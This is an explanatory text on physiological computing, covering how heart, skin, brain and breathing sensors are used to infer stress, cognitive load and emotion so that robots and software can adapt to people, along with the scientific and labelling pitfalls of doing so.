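# Inferring Emotion, Cognitive Load and Behaviour from Physiological Sensors for Socially Responsive Machines

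## What these systems measure and how a machine responds

Physiological computing uses signals from a person's body as live input to a machine. Software uses a person's heartbeat, palm sweat or brain activity to estimate a state that can't be seen directly, such as stress or mental effort, and the machine then changes how it behaves towards them. Researchers have tried this in cockpits, cars, teaching software and computer games, and with robots in factories. The field has several names, including affective computing when the estimated state is an emotion.

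### A robot arm and a chest strap

Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Trajectory Adaptation to Optimise the Trade-off between Human Cognitive Ergonomics*, had twelve volunteers pack boxes with an industrial robot arm. The arm fetched a box containing only three codes. The volunteer read the codes, found the matching objects, and set two of them down in an area that both could reach, where the arm picked them up and put them in the box. The volunteer added the third object, closed the box and moved it aside while the arm went for the next one. The volunteer wore a chest strap like those runners use, and how the arm moved depended on what the strap recorded.

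The first of the four steps was sensing. The strap recorded the heart's electrical activity as an electrocardiogram (ECG) and sent it by Bluetooth to a computer, which located each heartbeat and measured the time to the next.

The computer then inferred changes in cognitive load, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Every 30 seconds it averaged the intervals between heartbeats and compared the result with the previous average and with the person's resting average, recorded beforehand. If the average interval had shortened by more than 20 milliseconds and was below the resting value, the program counted this as a rise in cognitive load. For someone whose heart beats 75 times a minute, a 20-millisecond shortening means about two extra beats a minute. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe the measure as heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in time between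 successive beats, but an average interval is heart rate in another form.

The system chose from about fifteen ways for the arm to travel along each path, which the researchers had worked out in advance and ordered from the smoothest and slowest to the fastest and jerkiest. Every participant began at the eighth. A rise in estimated load moved the choice towards the smooth end, with larger changes moving it further, and a lengthening interval between heartbeats moved it towards the fast end. The rule favoured speed, because a shortening of the interval had to pass the 20-millisecond threshold to slow the arm, while any lengthening sped it up by at least one step as long as the heartbeat was outside the range that the researchers took to indicate stress. A separate check slowed the arm by one step if the interval had gradually fallen to a low value without any single large drop.

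Finally, the arm carried out the chosen motion. The volunteer saw it move differently, their heart may or may not have responded, and the next 30 seconds of data went back into the comparison. This makes the system a closed loop, meaning that it senses a person's state, changes its behaviour, and senses the effect. The pairs packed about 1.0 boxes a minute this way, compared with 1.3 when the arm was always at its fastest and 0.3 when it was always at its smoothest.

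*Fundamentals of physiological computing* (Fairclough, 2008) describes the same cycle in general terms as the biocybernetic loop. A program can compare a person's state with a fixed reference, such as a resting heart rate, or with the last measurement. The chest-strap system did both. A program can also sort the person's state into a category, such as negative or positive emotion. Because the loop picks up the person's reaction to each change, a system could in principle learn which responses suit that person.

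The steps depend on one another, and *Physiological Computing* (Jacucci, Fairclough and Solovey, 2015) sets out what each requires. The measure must be a valid sign of the psychological state, the sensor must deliver good data outside the laboratory, the analysis must keep up in real time, and the resulting action must be prompt and make sense to the user. Jacucci and colleagues add that researchers often study these requirements in isolation. Even a very accurate heartbeat detector is of little use to a packer whose heart is beating faster only because of lifting.

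### Three families of state

**Affective states** are how a person feels. Researchers describe them broadly by arousal, which is how activated someone is, from calm to excited, and valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. A person who has just won a prize and a person who has just had a fright may be equally aroused and differ only in valence. Researchers also work with named emotions, usually happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust, and with stress, a response to external pressure or challenge.

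**Cognitive states** relate to mental work. They include cognitive load, attention (selecting what to concentrate on) and fatigue (a loss of energy and mental efficiency).

**Behavioural states** concern what a person is about to do or how they are taking part. Intention to move is the preparation before a movement. Engagement is sustained involvement in a task. Noticing an error is also a behavioural state. The brain reacts when something goes wrong, and a machine can use that reaction as a sign that its last action was unwelcome.

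Other writers classify these states differently. Morandini, Currò and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Robots Adapting Their Behavior Based on Workers' Psychological States*, class fatigue as emotion and engagement as cognition, and Lagomarsino and colleagues sometimes use "stress" as a synonym for cognitive load. This synonym can mislead a designer into simplifying a task when that wouldn't help. Someone absorbed in a crossword has a high cognitive load without being stressed, and someone waiting in a dentist's chair may be stressed with almost nothing to work out.

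Most of the robot research concerns cognitive states more than emotional ones. Morandini and colleagues reviewed 23 experiments in which a robot adapted to a worker in real time. By their classification, the experiments used cognitive states 30 times, emotional states eight times and intentions to move three times. The experiments had 331 participants in total, or about 14 each.

### The nervous system behind the signals

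Many of the signals come from organs that the autonomic nervous system regulates without conscious control, including the heart, lungs, gut, pupils and sweat glands. This system has two branches. The sympathetic branch prepares the body for effort or danger by speeding up the heart and breathing, widening the pupils and making the palms sweat. The parasympathetic branch dominates in quiet conditions, when it slows the heart and supports digestion. Both branches are always active, and heart rate reflects the balance between them. Only the sympathetic branch controls the sweat glands of the palm, so researchers treat sweating there as a fairly direct sign of arousal.

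Two common signals do not come from this system. Electrodes on the scalp pick up brain activity, and electrodes over a muscle pick up its contractions, which are mostly voluntary. The table lists the main signals and the states that researchers estimate from each, according to *Sense4HRI* (Scheibl, Leichert and colleagues, 2026).

| Signal | What it reflects | States estimated from it |
|---|---|---|
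| Electrodermal activity (EDA) | Sweat gland activity, through the skin's electrical conductance | Arousal, cognitive load |
| Electrocardiography (ECG) | The heart's electrical activity, and so the timing of each beat | Stress, physical effort |
| Photoplethysmography (PPG) | The pulse, through changes in blood volume under the skin | Anxiety, mental effort |
| Breathing | Rate and pattern of breaths, partly automatic and partly voluntary | Arousal, cognitive load, effort |
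| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain | Cognitive load, stress |
| Pupil size | Autonomic control of the iris, and the light in the room | Cognitive load, arousal, trust |
| Muscle activity (electromyography, EMG) | Electrical activity of contracting muscles | Intention to move |

No row pairs one signal exclusively with one state. *Survey on Physiological Computing in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2023) warns that pleasant and unpleasant events can produce similar skin conductance, and recommends adding a second sensor. Fairclough gives the example of tutoring software that would offer help whenever a learner's blood pressure rises, on the theory that the learner is frustrated. Blood pressure also rises when people enjoy a challenge, so the software would sometimes interrupt a learner who is doing well.

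### How a machine responds

A machine responds socially when it changes how it behaves towards a person because of that person's state, and it needs no face or voice to do so. Zander and Krol (2017), in *Team PhyPA*, compare this with ordinary tact. People put off asking for help when they see that a colleague is busy, and a computer that could tell when its user was deep in thought could likewise hold back its notifications.

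In the box-packing experiment, the machine responds by changing its speed. Morandini and colleagues describe robots that change the timing of a handover when a worker's attention shifts, vary how often they send messages, or take over a larger share of the task. In one plastics-moulding set-up, the system redistributed work and suggested a rest break when EDA and heart signals indicated high stress or fatigue. In another experiment, a remotely operated robot applied guiding forces to help an operator under strain. Fairclough's review describes a version of the video game Pong that became easier when the player's body signals suggested anxiety and harder when they did not.

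Distance matters as well, and it interacts with everything else. In a later experiment, Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023), in *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, let a robot find out by trial and error how each of twelve people liked to receive a mug. It varied the mug's orientation, the distance at which it stopped and the speed of its approach, and after each handover it computed a score:

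score = ⅓ × (mental ease + bodily comfort + robot economy)

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Mental ease combines how promptly the person began to move with how steadily their head pointed at the mug. Bodily comfort reflects the worst posture the person took during the exchange, and robot economy is high when the robot's arm uses little energy. Lagomarsino and colleagues included robot economy because a robot that does everything to spare the person's arm can make long, contorted movements that people find unpleasant. The robot used no heart or skin sensors because reaction time and posture were enough for the purpose.

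To decide whether a machine should give help or withdraw it, a designer needs to consider the person's state as well as what the person is there to do, which no sensor can measure. Fairclough describes one system that automated parts of a task when it classified the operator as overloaded, and others that switched automation off when the operator's attention had drifted, so that the person had to take part again.

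### Deliberate control and uninvited inference

People can also use body signals to operate a machine on purpose. Zander and Krol asked seven experienced pilots to steer a flight simulator left and right by imagining hand or foot movements, which changes the EEG over the part of the brain that controls movement. For three pilots, the software told the imagined movements apart with 94 percent accuracy on average, and they held their course within the margins required of professional pilots. For three others, accuracy was between 51 and 58 percent, where guessing would give 50. Jacucci and colleagues class this kind of brain-computer control as an extension of the body, because the user feels that they are the one acting.

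Inference works without any such intention. In another of Zander and Krol's experiments, nineteen people watched a cursor jump around a grid of sixteen points and judged whether each jump brought it closer to a target. Software detected their brains' automatic reactions to each jump and made the directions that drew favourable reactions more likely. The participants did not know that they were influencing the cursor, which needed 13 moves on average to reach the target, compared with 27 when it moved at random.

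Some systems respond to signals that people only partly control. Zander and Krol also staged a contest on German television in which two players competed to relax more deeply while a small drone flew towards whoever was losing. The players relaxed deliberately but reacted involuntarily to the approaching drone. In *Breathe with Me*, Wald, Maimon and colleagues (2025) had 26 people operate a robot arm with a game controller, and made the arm rise and fall slightly with their breathing. They chose breath because people can control it better than heart rate or skin conductance. The arm followed the breath directly, and the software did not infer anyone's state of mind.

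The difference matters most when the machine makes a mistake. If a simulator turns left when the pilot has given an imagined command to turn right, the pilot knows at once that something has failed. The volunteer had agreed to wear the chest strap but gave the arm no command, and so had nothing to check its behaviour against. If the arm had slowed down for a bad reason, the volunteer would have noticed only that it was slow.

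### How the field developed

The loop began in aviation. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, worked at NASA's Langley Research Center on how much of a flight deck to automate. Their system read an operator's EEG, computed an index of engagement, and switched a set of tasks between manual and automatic control accordingly. The index that did best was

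engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

where power is the strength of the EEG signal within a band of frequencies. Beta waves (roughly 13 to 25 cycles a second) tend to accompany focused attention and alpha waves (8 to 12) relaxed wakefulness, while theta waves (4 to 8) vary with mental workload.

Pope and colleagues first used the loop to choose between candidate formulas for the engagement index. They ran it with negative feedback, so that each switch counteracted the change in the index, and then with positive feedback, so that each switch amplified it. An index that tracked engagement should keep the system stable under negative feedback and make it unstable under positive feedback.

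Research on emotion began separately. Picard, an MIT faculty member, defined affective computing in 1995 as "computing that relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion", and argued for it in a 1997 book. In *Affective Computing*, Picard (2010) recalled that people had thought the idea ludicrous.

Fairclough's review, published online in 2008 and in print in 2009, united the two lines of work as physiological computing. It treated the pilot's engagement and the game player's frustration as inputs to the same kind of loop, with the same unsolved problems of validity, design and ethics. Some years later, in *Applications and Issues for Physiological Computing Systems*, Fairclough, Plácido da Silva and colleagues still judged the benefits "largely unrealised" and thought researchers had concentrated on building the systems and neglected the question of what they were for.

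Scheibl and colleagues found in 2026 that ROS 2, a widely used software platform for robots, still had no broadly adopted way to connect body sensors, so they wrote software to do it. Their demonstration uses heart rate and a camera's reading of the face to label a person calm, alert or stressed. It works for only one user at a time, because the software treats whoever is in front of the camera as the person wearing the sensor.

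## Deciding which state to infer and how to label it

Scheibl and colleagues wrote a program that sorts people into calm, alert and stressed, categories that someone had to choose. Training a model to do this sorting also requires examples, which are stretches of recorded signal labelled with the state the model should reproduce. The choices of states and labels come before any work on sensors or algorithms, and errors in them are hard to spot later. A model trained on wrong labels learns the wrong thing but can still score well, because the developers test it against the same wrong labels.

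### Reasoning from the signal back to the state

A packer's heart may speed up from stress or only from lifting, so one bodily change can have several causes. The body can also respond differently to the same state, as when a frightened person runs or freezes and the heart reacts differently in each case.

In 1990, the psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary classified the relationships between bodily signals and psychological states by whether a signal accompanies one state or several, and whether the relationship holds in every setting or only in some. An invariant accompanies a single state in every setting, and few bodily signals, if any, qualify. A marker accompanies a single state within a particular setting. Pupil size, for example, can be a marker of mental effort only while the lighting is constant, because light also changes it. A signal that accompanies several states is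 a concomitant if the relationship holds across settings and an outcome if it does not. A designer can usually hope for a marker at best, so the definition of the target state should include the setting.

Laboratory experiments mostly run from state to signal: researchers make people stressed and measure what their hearts do. A machine has to go from signal to state, which researchers call reverse inference. Bayes' rule relates the two directions:

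P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

The left-hand side is the probability that the person is in the state given the signal, which is what the machine needs. The experiment estimates P(signal | state), the probability of the signal when someone is in the state. P(state) is how common the state is, and P(signal) is how common the signal is, whatever its cause.

Suppose that a packer is stressed during 10 of every 100 half-minutes, and that the packer's heart rate is high in 8 of those 10. Lifting and walking raise it in 36 of the other 90. Heart rate is therefore high in 44 half-minutes out of 100, and the rule gives

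P(stress | high heart rate) = 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.44 = 0.18

Stress raises this packer's heart rate, but a high heart rate coincides with stress less than one time in five. If the same person worked at a desk, where heart rate was high in only 5 of the 90 unstressed half-minutes, the probability of stress given a high heart rate would be 0.08 / 0.13, or about 62 percent. The person responds to stress the same way in both jobs, and the probabilities differ only because fewer other things raise heart rate at the desk.

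For a choice between two states, a designer can write the rule once for each and divide, which removes P(signal):

P(anger | signal) / P(fear | signal) = [P(signal | anger) / P(signal | fear)] × [P(anger) / P(fear)]

If the signal is equally likely in anger and in fear, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the measurement adds nothing to what the designer could have guessed from the situation. Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether any bodily pattern gives a ratio far from 1.

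### The dispute over bodily signatures

*Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (Kreibig, 2010) reviews 134 publications on how emotions affect heartbeat, breathing, sweating and other automatic functions in healthy people. It covers sixteen emotions, including pride, relief and suspense as well as anger and fear. Kreibig concluded that the bodily response is considerably specific to the emotion, provided that one distinguishes subtypes, such as disgust at contamination and disgust at injury. Such specificity is anatomically possible because separate nerve pathways serve each organ, so the body can produce many different combinations of responses. Kreibig cites work showing these separate pathways, which replaced the earlier view that the sympathetic branch of the nervous system switched on everywhere at once.

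Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They pooled just over 200 laboratory studies, with 8,443 participants, in which researchers induced anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state. For each bodily measure, they calculated the average change from a resting baseline in standard deviations, so 0.5 means a rise of half a standard deviation.

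Many measures rose by similar amounts in different emotions. The number of skin conductance responses (brief jumps in the skin's conductance) rose by between 0.45 and 0.61 in all five emotions. Heart rate rose by 0.52 in anger and 0.49 in fear, and breathing rate rose by 0.47 in happiness and 0.41 in sadness. Even neutral material raised systolic blood pressure by 0.32. Some responses differed more between emotions. Diastolic blood pressure, for example, rose by 0.57 in anger and 0.14 in fear, but the estimate for fear was so imprecise that its margin of error overlapped with the one for anger.

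Studies of the same emotion also disagreed. For heart rate in fear, about 83 percent of the variability between results was beyond what chance would produce. Siegel and colleagues found that the differences in method they tested, such as whether researchers used films or asked people to imagine a scene, accounted for at most about 5 percent of the variance in any emotion. The averages may also be too high, because journals tend to publish positive results. Under a severe assumption about this bias, the average bodily change in sadness fell from 0.30 to 0.14.

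The two reviews differ partly because they counted differently. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig reported the most typical response for each emotion without giving larger studies more weight or defining "typical" in numbers. Splitting an emotion into subtypes is right if, for example, two kinds of disgust have opposite effects on the heart, because an average over both will show nothing. But each subtype then rests on fewer studies, so some patterns will look distinctive by chance.

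For someone building a machine, the 2018 analysis is the better guide to single measures because it weights the evidence and measures the spread, which determines how often a guess about one person on one occasion will be right. However, it covers only laboratory work up to 2013, and it leaves out 183 studies that compared an emotion with a neutral condition instead of with rest, because the two comparisons gave systematically different results. Several of its authors also developed one of the theories in dispute.

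### Three theories of emotion

Basic-emotion theorists hold that a handful of emotions evolved to deal with recurring problems, and that each has its own bodily pattern. Kreibig cites a supporting argument from the psychologist Gerhard Stemmler that emotions serve different goals, so the body should protect itself and prepare for action differently in each. In a pooled analysis of fear and anger, which are both unpleasant and highly aroused states, Stemmler found considerable bodily differences.

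Basic-emotion theorists' best reply to Siegel and colleagues is that averages of single measures can hide a pattern. If heart rate and blood pressure always rose or fell together in anger but always moved in opposite directions in fear, each measure could have the same average in both emotions, yet looking at the two together would distinguish the emotions every time. Several research teams have trained classifiers on many measures at once, and these distinguish emotions better than chance.

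Siegel and colleagues also tried this by training a classifier on the pooled studies. It picked the correct category out of six 31.5 percent of the time, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing among six equally common categories. But a program that always answered "anger" would have scored about as well, because anger made up 76 of the 247 entries in their data. This was still a weak test of the reply, because more than half of the values were missing and had to be estimated, and each data point was the average of a whole study, which erases any pattern within individual people.

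Their other response is stronger. Two teams induced emotions with the same films and music, and each found a combination of signals that distinguished the emotions, but the combinations differed. A classifier can also succeed without finding anything that people in the same emotion have in common, because each case only has to be closer to that emotion's average than to the others. Siegel and colleagues compare these averages to the size of the average middle-class American family, which was 3.13 people in 2014, although no actual family had 3.13 members. So multivariate classifiers can tell emotions apart within an experiment, but nobody has yet shown that they find a signature that a designer could use in a factory.

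Some basic-emotion theorists also argue that laboratory emotions are too mild to produce the patterns, and that real-life emotions would produce them. They may be right, but designers can't rely on the patterns until someone has recorded them.

Appraisal theorists start from a person's judgements about whether an event matters to them, who is responsible for it, and whether they can cope. Stress, on this account, follows from judging that the demands exceed one's resources, which explains why the same examination terrifies one student and bores another. Appraisal theorists disagree about whether each emotion has a characteristic bodily response. Their best reply to the obvious objection that no sensor can detect a judgement is that a machine often has other evidence about it. For example, a robot's software can record how much time a worker has left, whether they have done the task before,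 and whether the robot has just dropped something.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a senior author of the 2018 analysis, has developed the theory of constructed emotion, which holds that "anger" is a concept people use to group very different events. According to the theory, the body responds to the demands of each situation, so the heart does different work when an angry person shouts, cries, or sits silently through a meeting. If the theory is right, the variation between studies is to be expected.

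Critics can object that this view is hard to refute, because under the predictions that Siegel and colleagues set out, the theory would fit either no distinctive pattern or one that exists only as a statistical summary. They also acknowledge that few studies had deliberately varied the situation or measured how much energy people's actions required, so the link between situation and bodily response is largely untested. Defenders can reply that the evidence would have counted against the theory if studies of each emotion had agreed closely with one another and differed from studies of other emotions.

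The theories have different implications for whether a model can be reused in a new setting. If basic-emotion theorists are right, a model trained on strong, clear examples of anger should work there. If appraisal theorists are right, the model should work where people evaluate events in the same way. If emotions are constructed, the designer should expect to need new data for each setting. Collecting new data is the safer plan because it does little harm under any of the theories.

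### Arousal, stress or anger

Arousal is the least specific of the three. Skin conductance responses increased in every emotion that Siegel and colleagues examined, so an increase is reasonable evidence that a person is activated but doesn't show which emotion they feel. Because arousal doesn't distinguish alarm from enjoyment, it is a sensible target only when the machine's response would be acceptable in both cases, such as a robot postponing a message that can wait.

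The label "stress" implies that something is wrong, and so it seems to justify a response. But researchers use the word for time pressure, fear of being judged, mental overload and the bodily response to any of these, so "stress" alone is not a usable target. A designer who chooses it has to specify which meaning is intended, for example "feeling rushed while packing, according to the packer".

Anger is the hardest label to defend. The designer would have to distinguish it from fear, excitement and effort, and the pooled evidence gives no reason to expect that heartbeat and skin conductance alone can do this. People are also angry at someone or about something, which a chest strap cannot detect. In many applications, the designer doesn't need to infer the emotion. A robot that should stop offering parts when the worker is annoyed could respond to the worker pushing them away, which a camera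 can detect and the worker can confirm.

### Where labels come from

The easiest way to label physiological data is by the task the participant is doing. In the Trier Social Stress Test, participants give a speech and do mental arithmetic aloud in front of a panel that gives them no encouragement, and researchers label the whole period as stress. In an n-back task, people watch a series of letters and respond when the current letter matches the one that appeared n steps earlier. The 3-back version is harder than the 1-back, so researchers label it as high cognitive load. These labels require no separate annotation and have exact start and end times.

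Labels based on experimental conditions record what the researchers did to people, not how people experienced it. They also reflect everything else that differs between the conditions. Someone giving a speech is standing and talking, and both change heart rate and breathing. If people sit quietly during the comparison period, a model can score well by detecting speech.

Researchers also label similar tasks differently. Siegel and colleagues found some described as inducing fear in one study and anger in another, and they kept each team's own word. They left out tasks described only as "stress", unless other researchers consistently used the same task for one particular emotion. They therefore counted a test in which someone harassed the participant as anger, even if the researchers who ran it had called it stress. Anyone who merges public data sets by their labels may be combining different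 states under one name or splitting one state between two names.

In self-report, people rate their own state, for example on a scale from 1 (extremely relaxed) to 7 (extremely stressed). The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) has six scales, for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often combine them into one score, but this is a poor label for cognitive load in manual work, because heavy lifting can raise the total while mental demand is low. In ecological momentary assessment (EMA), people answer short questionnaires several times a day, so that the experience is still recent when they report it.

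Self-report is the natural label for feelings because only the person has direct access to how they feel. But people forget, present themselves in a good light, and use scales differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 3. Questions also interrupt people, so researchers can't ask every ten seconds, and a single answer has to label a long stretch of signal in which the feeling may have come and gone. A smartwatch's stress score can therefore disagree with its wearer's ratings because of these problems with self-report or because the score is wrong.

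Outside observers can label a video second by second without disturbing anybody. They suit states that are visible, such as turning away from a task. Since observers may disagree, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters most for rare states. Suppose two observers each label 82 percent of clips "calm" and the rest "stressed". They would agree on about 70 percent of clips by chance alone. If they agree on 80 percent, kappa is only 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. Even a high kappa shows only that the observers read faces the same way, and both may mistake a frown of concentration for displeasure.

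A compromise is to have people watch recordings of themselves afterwards and label their own states. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, used this method with people operating two robot arms remotely, one with each hand. The researchers argue that operators absorbed in a task show only subtle expressions, which observers and standard software often misread, and that questionnaires after a trial miss changes during it. They trained a model on the operators' labels, using video of the face, heart and breathing signals, and the movement of both arms.

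Liang and colleagues describe labels from self-review as reliable ground truth, but this assumption needs testing. An operator who watches the robot drop a part may infer from the drop that they were frustrated, whether or not they felt that way at the time. A simple check would be to have people rate a few moments live and compare those ratings with the later review, or to have them review the same recording again a week later.

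The same experiment shows how a list of labels can already contain a decision about how the system should respond. The researchers sort seven states into three groups: productive ("focused" and "happy"), adverse ("frustrated", "fatigued", "stressed" and "sad") and "neutral". The system adds up the probabilities of the four adverse states and offers the same robotic help if the total stays high. This is reasonable only if one response suits all four states. A frustrated operator may well want help with a difficult grip, but a tired operator may need a break, and a sad one may be thinking about something at home.

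### One experiment, labelled in two ways

Liu, Chiossi and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load*, collected both task labels and self-reports, so the two can be compared on the same data. Twenty-nine people each answered 48 multiple-choice questions on a computer. Half of the questions were easy (about 80 percent of people in earlier testing had got them right) and half were difficult (about 61.5 percent). Half of the questions in each group had a 15-second countdown. After every question, participants rated its difficulty and how stressed they had felt on seven-point scales. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded heartbeat, skin conductance, pupils, blinks and mouse movements.

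On average, people found the difficult questions harder and the timed ones more stressful. But some reported high stress on easy questions with a timer, and some reported low stress on difficult questions without one. The researchers then identified which signals changed with the imposed conditions and which changed with people's ratings. The table gives the direction of each statistically significant change.

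| Measure | Timer running | Reported stress | Difficult question | Reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance level | Up | Up | No clear change | Down |
| Skin conductance responses | Down | No clear change | Up | Up |
| Pupil size | No clear change | Up | No clear change | No clear change |
| Blinks | Down | No clear change | Up | Up |
| Pauses of the mouse cursor | Down | No clear change | Up | Up |
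| Heart rate and HRV | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

A researcher who labelled stress only by the timer would have concluded that it reduces blinking but doesn't affect the pupils, while one who used only the ratings would have concluded that it widens the pupils but doesn't affect blinking. Part of the difference may be that people answered faster with the timer. Easy questions took them 10.4 seconds on average with the timer and 13.5 without it, and difficult ones took 12.0 and 17.1. In a shorter period, people have less time to blink, pause the mouse or have a skin conductance response, so a model trained on the timer labels could learn to detect quick answers.

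Difficulty gave more consistent results. Blinks, pauses and skin conductance responses all increased with both the difficulty the researchers imposed and the difficulty people reported. A survey company trying to find its badly worded questions might be able to use either kind of label.

The skin conductance level, the slow-moving part of the signal, rose with reported stress and fell with reported difficulty. Each change was only about 3 percent of the average level, but a designer who put stress and cognitive load under one label would be averaging two opposite effects. Heart rate and HRV did not change clearly with any of the four, though periods of 10 to 17 seconds contain few beats from which to measure variability. The chest-strap system that slowed a robot arm relied on the heartbeat to estimate cognitive load, but it averaged over 30 seconds.

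Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers to sort each question into one of four categories: relaxed and easy, relaxed and difficult, stressed and easy, or stressed and difficult. They did this once with categories from the imposed conditions and once with categories from the ratings. They report accuracy, which is the share of questions put in the right category, and macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the four categories so that a rare category counts as much as a common one. The results for the random forest, which combines many decision trees, were as follows:

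| Source of labels | Tested on | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed conditions | Other questions, same people | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ratings | Other questions, same people | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Imposed conditions | New people | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Ratings | New people | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained on ratings "substantially outperformed" those trained on conditions. The accuracy figures support this, but the macro-F1 figures do not. The two kinds of model tie on macro-F1 when tested on people seen in training, and the models trained on ratings score slightly lower on new people.

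The likely reason is how common each category was. The researchers imposed each condition on a quarter of the questions, but they could not control how many questions people would find relaxing and easy. If half of all questions fell into one category, a model that always chose it would be right 50 percent of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.17. The comparison also favours the ratings because the researchers removed every question with a neutral rating of 4 before training on them. Those questions are probably the hardest to classify, and a working survey system would have to handle them all the time.

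The experiment shows that the two labels lead to different conclusions about what the body does, but not that how people feel is easier to detect than what they are doing. Liu and colleagues don't treat either label as the single truth. A designer has to choose the label that fits the system's purpose. If the system will offer a break to people who feel stressed, it should learn from reports of feeling stressed, even when a label from the clock gives a better score. If the purpose is only to know whether a clock is running, the system needs no sensors, because the computer already has that information.

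### A checklist for a defensible target

- Write the target as one sentence that includes the task, the period and the evidence, such as "the packer rates time pressure at 5 or more out of 7 for the last two minutes of packing".
- Write down what the machine will do when it detects the state. Where two states call for different actions, give them separate labels, and where they call for the same action, consider merging them.
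- List everything else in that setting that changes the signal in the same direction. Record the main ones, such as movement, speech and light, and include calm periods that contain them in the training data.
- Match the label to the claim. Use self-report for a feeling, task conditions for a demand, and observers for visible behaviour. If the product will claim to detect stress, labels from a difficulty setting are not enough.
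- Collect another kind of label for at least part of the data, and look at the cases where the two disagree before training anything.
- Measure how repeatable the labels are by having people or observers label some of the same material again. A model can't be shown to be more reliable than the labels used to test it.
- Count how often each label occurs, keep the ambiguous cases, and report the score that a program would get by always choosing the commonest label.
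- Try the cheap alternatives. In the question-answering experiment, response time alone gave an accuracy of only 27 percent, so the other measures did add something. In another task a stopwatch, a record of errors or a direct question may do as well as a sensor.
- Decide in advance what result would make you drop the target. If the signals can't separate anger from effort in your setting, fall back to arousal and choose a response that is harmless when the person is merely busy.

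## Choosing sensors and cleaning the signals

A target such as "the packer rates time pressure at 5 or more out of 7 for the last two minutes" rules out some sensors. The signal has to react within two minutes, and the sensor has to keep working while the person packs. Electrodes on the fingertips get in the way of handling boxes, and a camera that measures pupils cannot see them whenever the person looks down.

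### What each sensor picks up

| Signal | Method | Speed | What else changes it | Effect of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA | Small current between two electrodes on the fingers, palm or wrist | Brief responses start 1 to 4 seconds after an event; the underlying level drifts over minutes | Heat, humidity, surprise, deep breaths | Electrodes slip or press harder, causing sudden jumps |
| ECG | Voltage between electrodes on the chest | Every beat; heart rate can change within a few seconds | Exertion, posture, breathing, caffeine | Muscles add noise, but the sharp beats often remain visible |
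| PPG | Light shone into the skin, usually at the wrist | Every pulse, a fraction of a second after the heartbeat | As for ECG, plus cold hands and pressure on the sensor | The sensor shifts, and rhythmic movement can look like a pulse |
| Breathing | Stretch of a band around the chest | A breath takes several seconds, so a rate needs several breaths | Talking, exertion, deliberate control | Bending and reaching stretch the band |
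| EEG | Tiny voltages between electrodes on the scalp | Fractions of a second | Blinks, drowsiness, a clenched jaw | Neck muscles and swinging cables can swamp the signal |
| Near-infrared brain imaging (fNIRS) | Light sent through the scalp, which returns weaker where there is more blood | Blood flow peaks roughly 5 seconds after brain activity | Blood flow in the scalp, blood pressure, room light | Light sources lift off the skin, and tilting the head shifts blood |
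| Pupil size | Infrared camera on glasses or a desk | About a second for mental effort, less for light | Brightness, direction of gaze, age, some drugs | Blinks and head turns hide the pupil |
| Muscle activity (EMG) | Voltage between electrodes over a muscle | Tens of milliseconds before the movement | Muscle fatigue, activity in neighbouring muscles | Electrodes slide over the muscle |

Careful placement avoids some of these problems. *MultiPhysio-HRC* (2025), a dataset of people working with an industrial robot, used a chest position for the ECG that reduced noise from arm movements. The EDA electrodes were on two fingers of the non-dominant hand, and the EMG sensor was on the trapezius, the muscle between neck and shoulder.

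EDA sensors work best on the palm and fingers, where sweat glands are densest, but a wristband is easier to wear. Heat can distort the readings at either site. According to *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*, sweating often starts before a person notices that they are too warm, so the signal in a warming workshop can look like rising arousal.

A flat electrodermal activity (EDA) signal doesn't show that someone is calm, because some people barely respond. In *Fear expression is suppressed by tyrosine administration*, 8 of 56 people never gave a measurable skin response to the stimulus the researchers were teaching them to fear. In *Emotion anticipation and processing in depression*, 50 of 85 people stayed below the detection threshold in more than half of the trials.

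The choice of device matters too. Peeters, Dirks and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement*, put two EDA devices on the same wrist of 53 people, with the electrodes about a centimetre apart. They excluded 12 people because one device or the other gave an unusable signal. For the remaining 41, the average correlation between the two signals was only 0.30. Both devices detected a clear rise when people walked along a virtual plank 80 storeys up. During a milder colour-naming test, one device showed a rise in all four measures and the other in only two. Without a finger recording as a reference, the study can't show which device was more accurate, but a threshold tuned on one clearly won't transfer to the other.

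A single accelerometer on the chest can sometimes replace separate heart and breathing sensors, because a heartbeat makes the chest wall vibrate and a breath makes it rise. Rahmani, Berkvens and Weyn (2024) extracted both signals this way in *Seismocardiography for Emotion Recognition*. The accelerometer also records every other movement of the chest, so it best suits people who sit still for long periods.

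### Cameras, radar and sensors inside the robot

A camera can measure a pulse without touching anyone. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the face and slightly changes the skin's colour. Software averages the colour over a patch of cheek or forehead to find the rhythm. The method needs steady light and a visible, fairly still face.

Radar measures chest movement by reflecting radio waves off the chest. Breathing moves the chest by several millimetres and a heartbeat by well under one, so radar measures breathing much more easily than pulse. It works in the dark and through clothing. However, a reaching arm produces a far larger reflection than a heartbeat, and a second person in the beam adds their movements to the signal. If the radar or camera is on a moving robot, the software has to subtract the robot's own motion.

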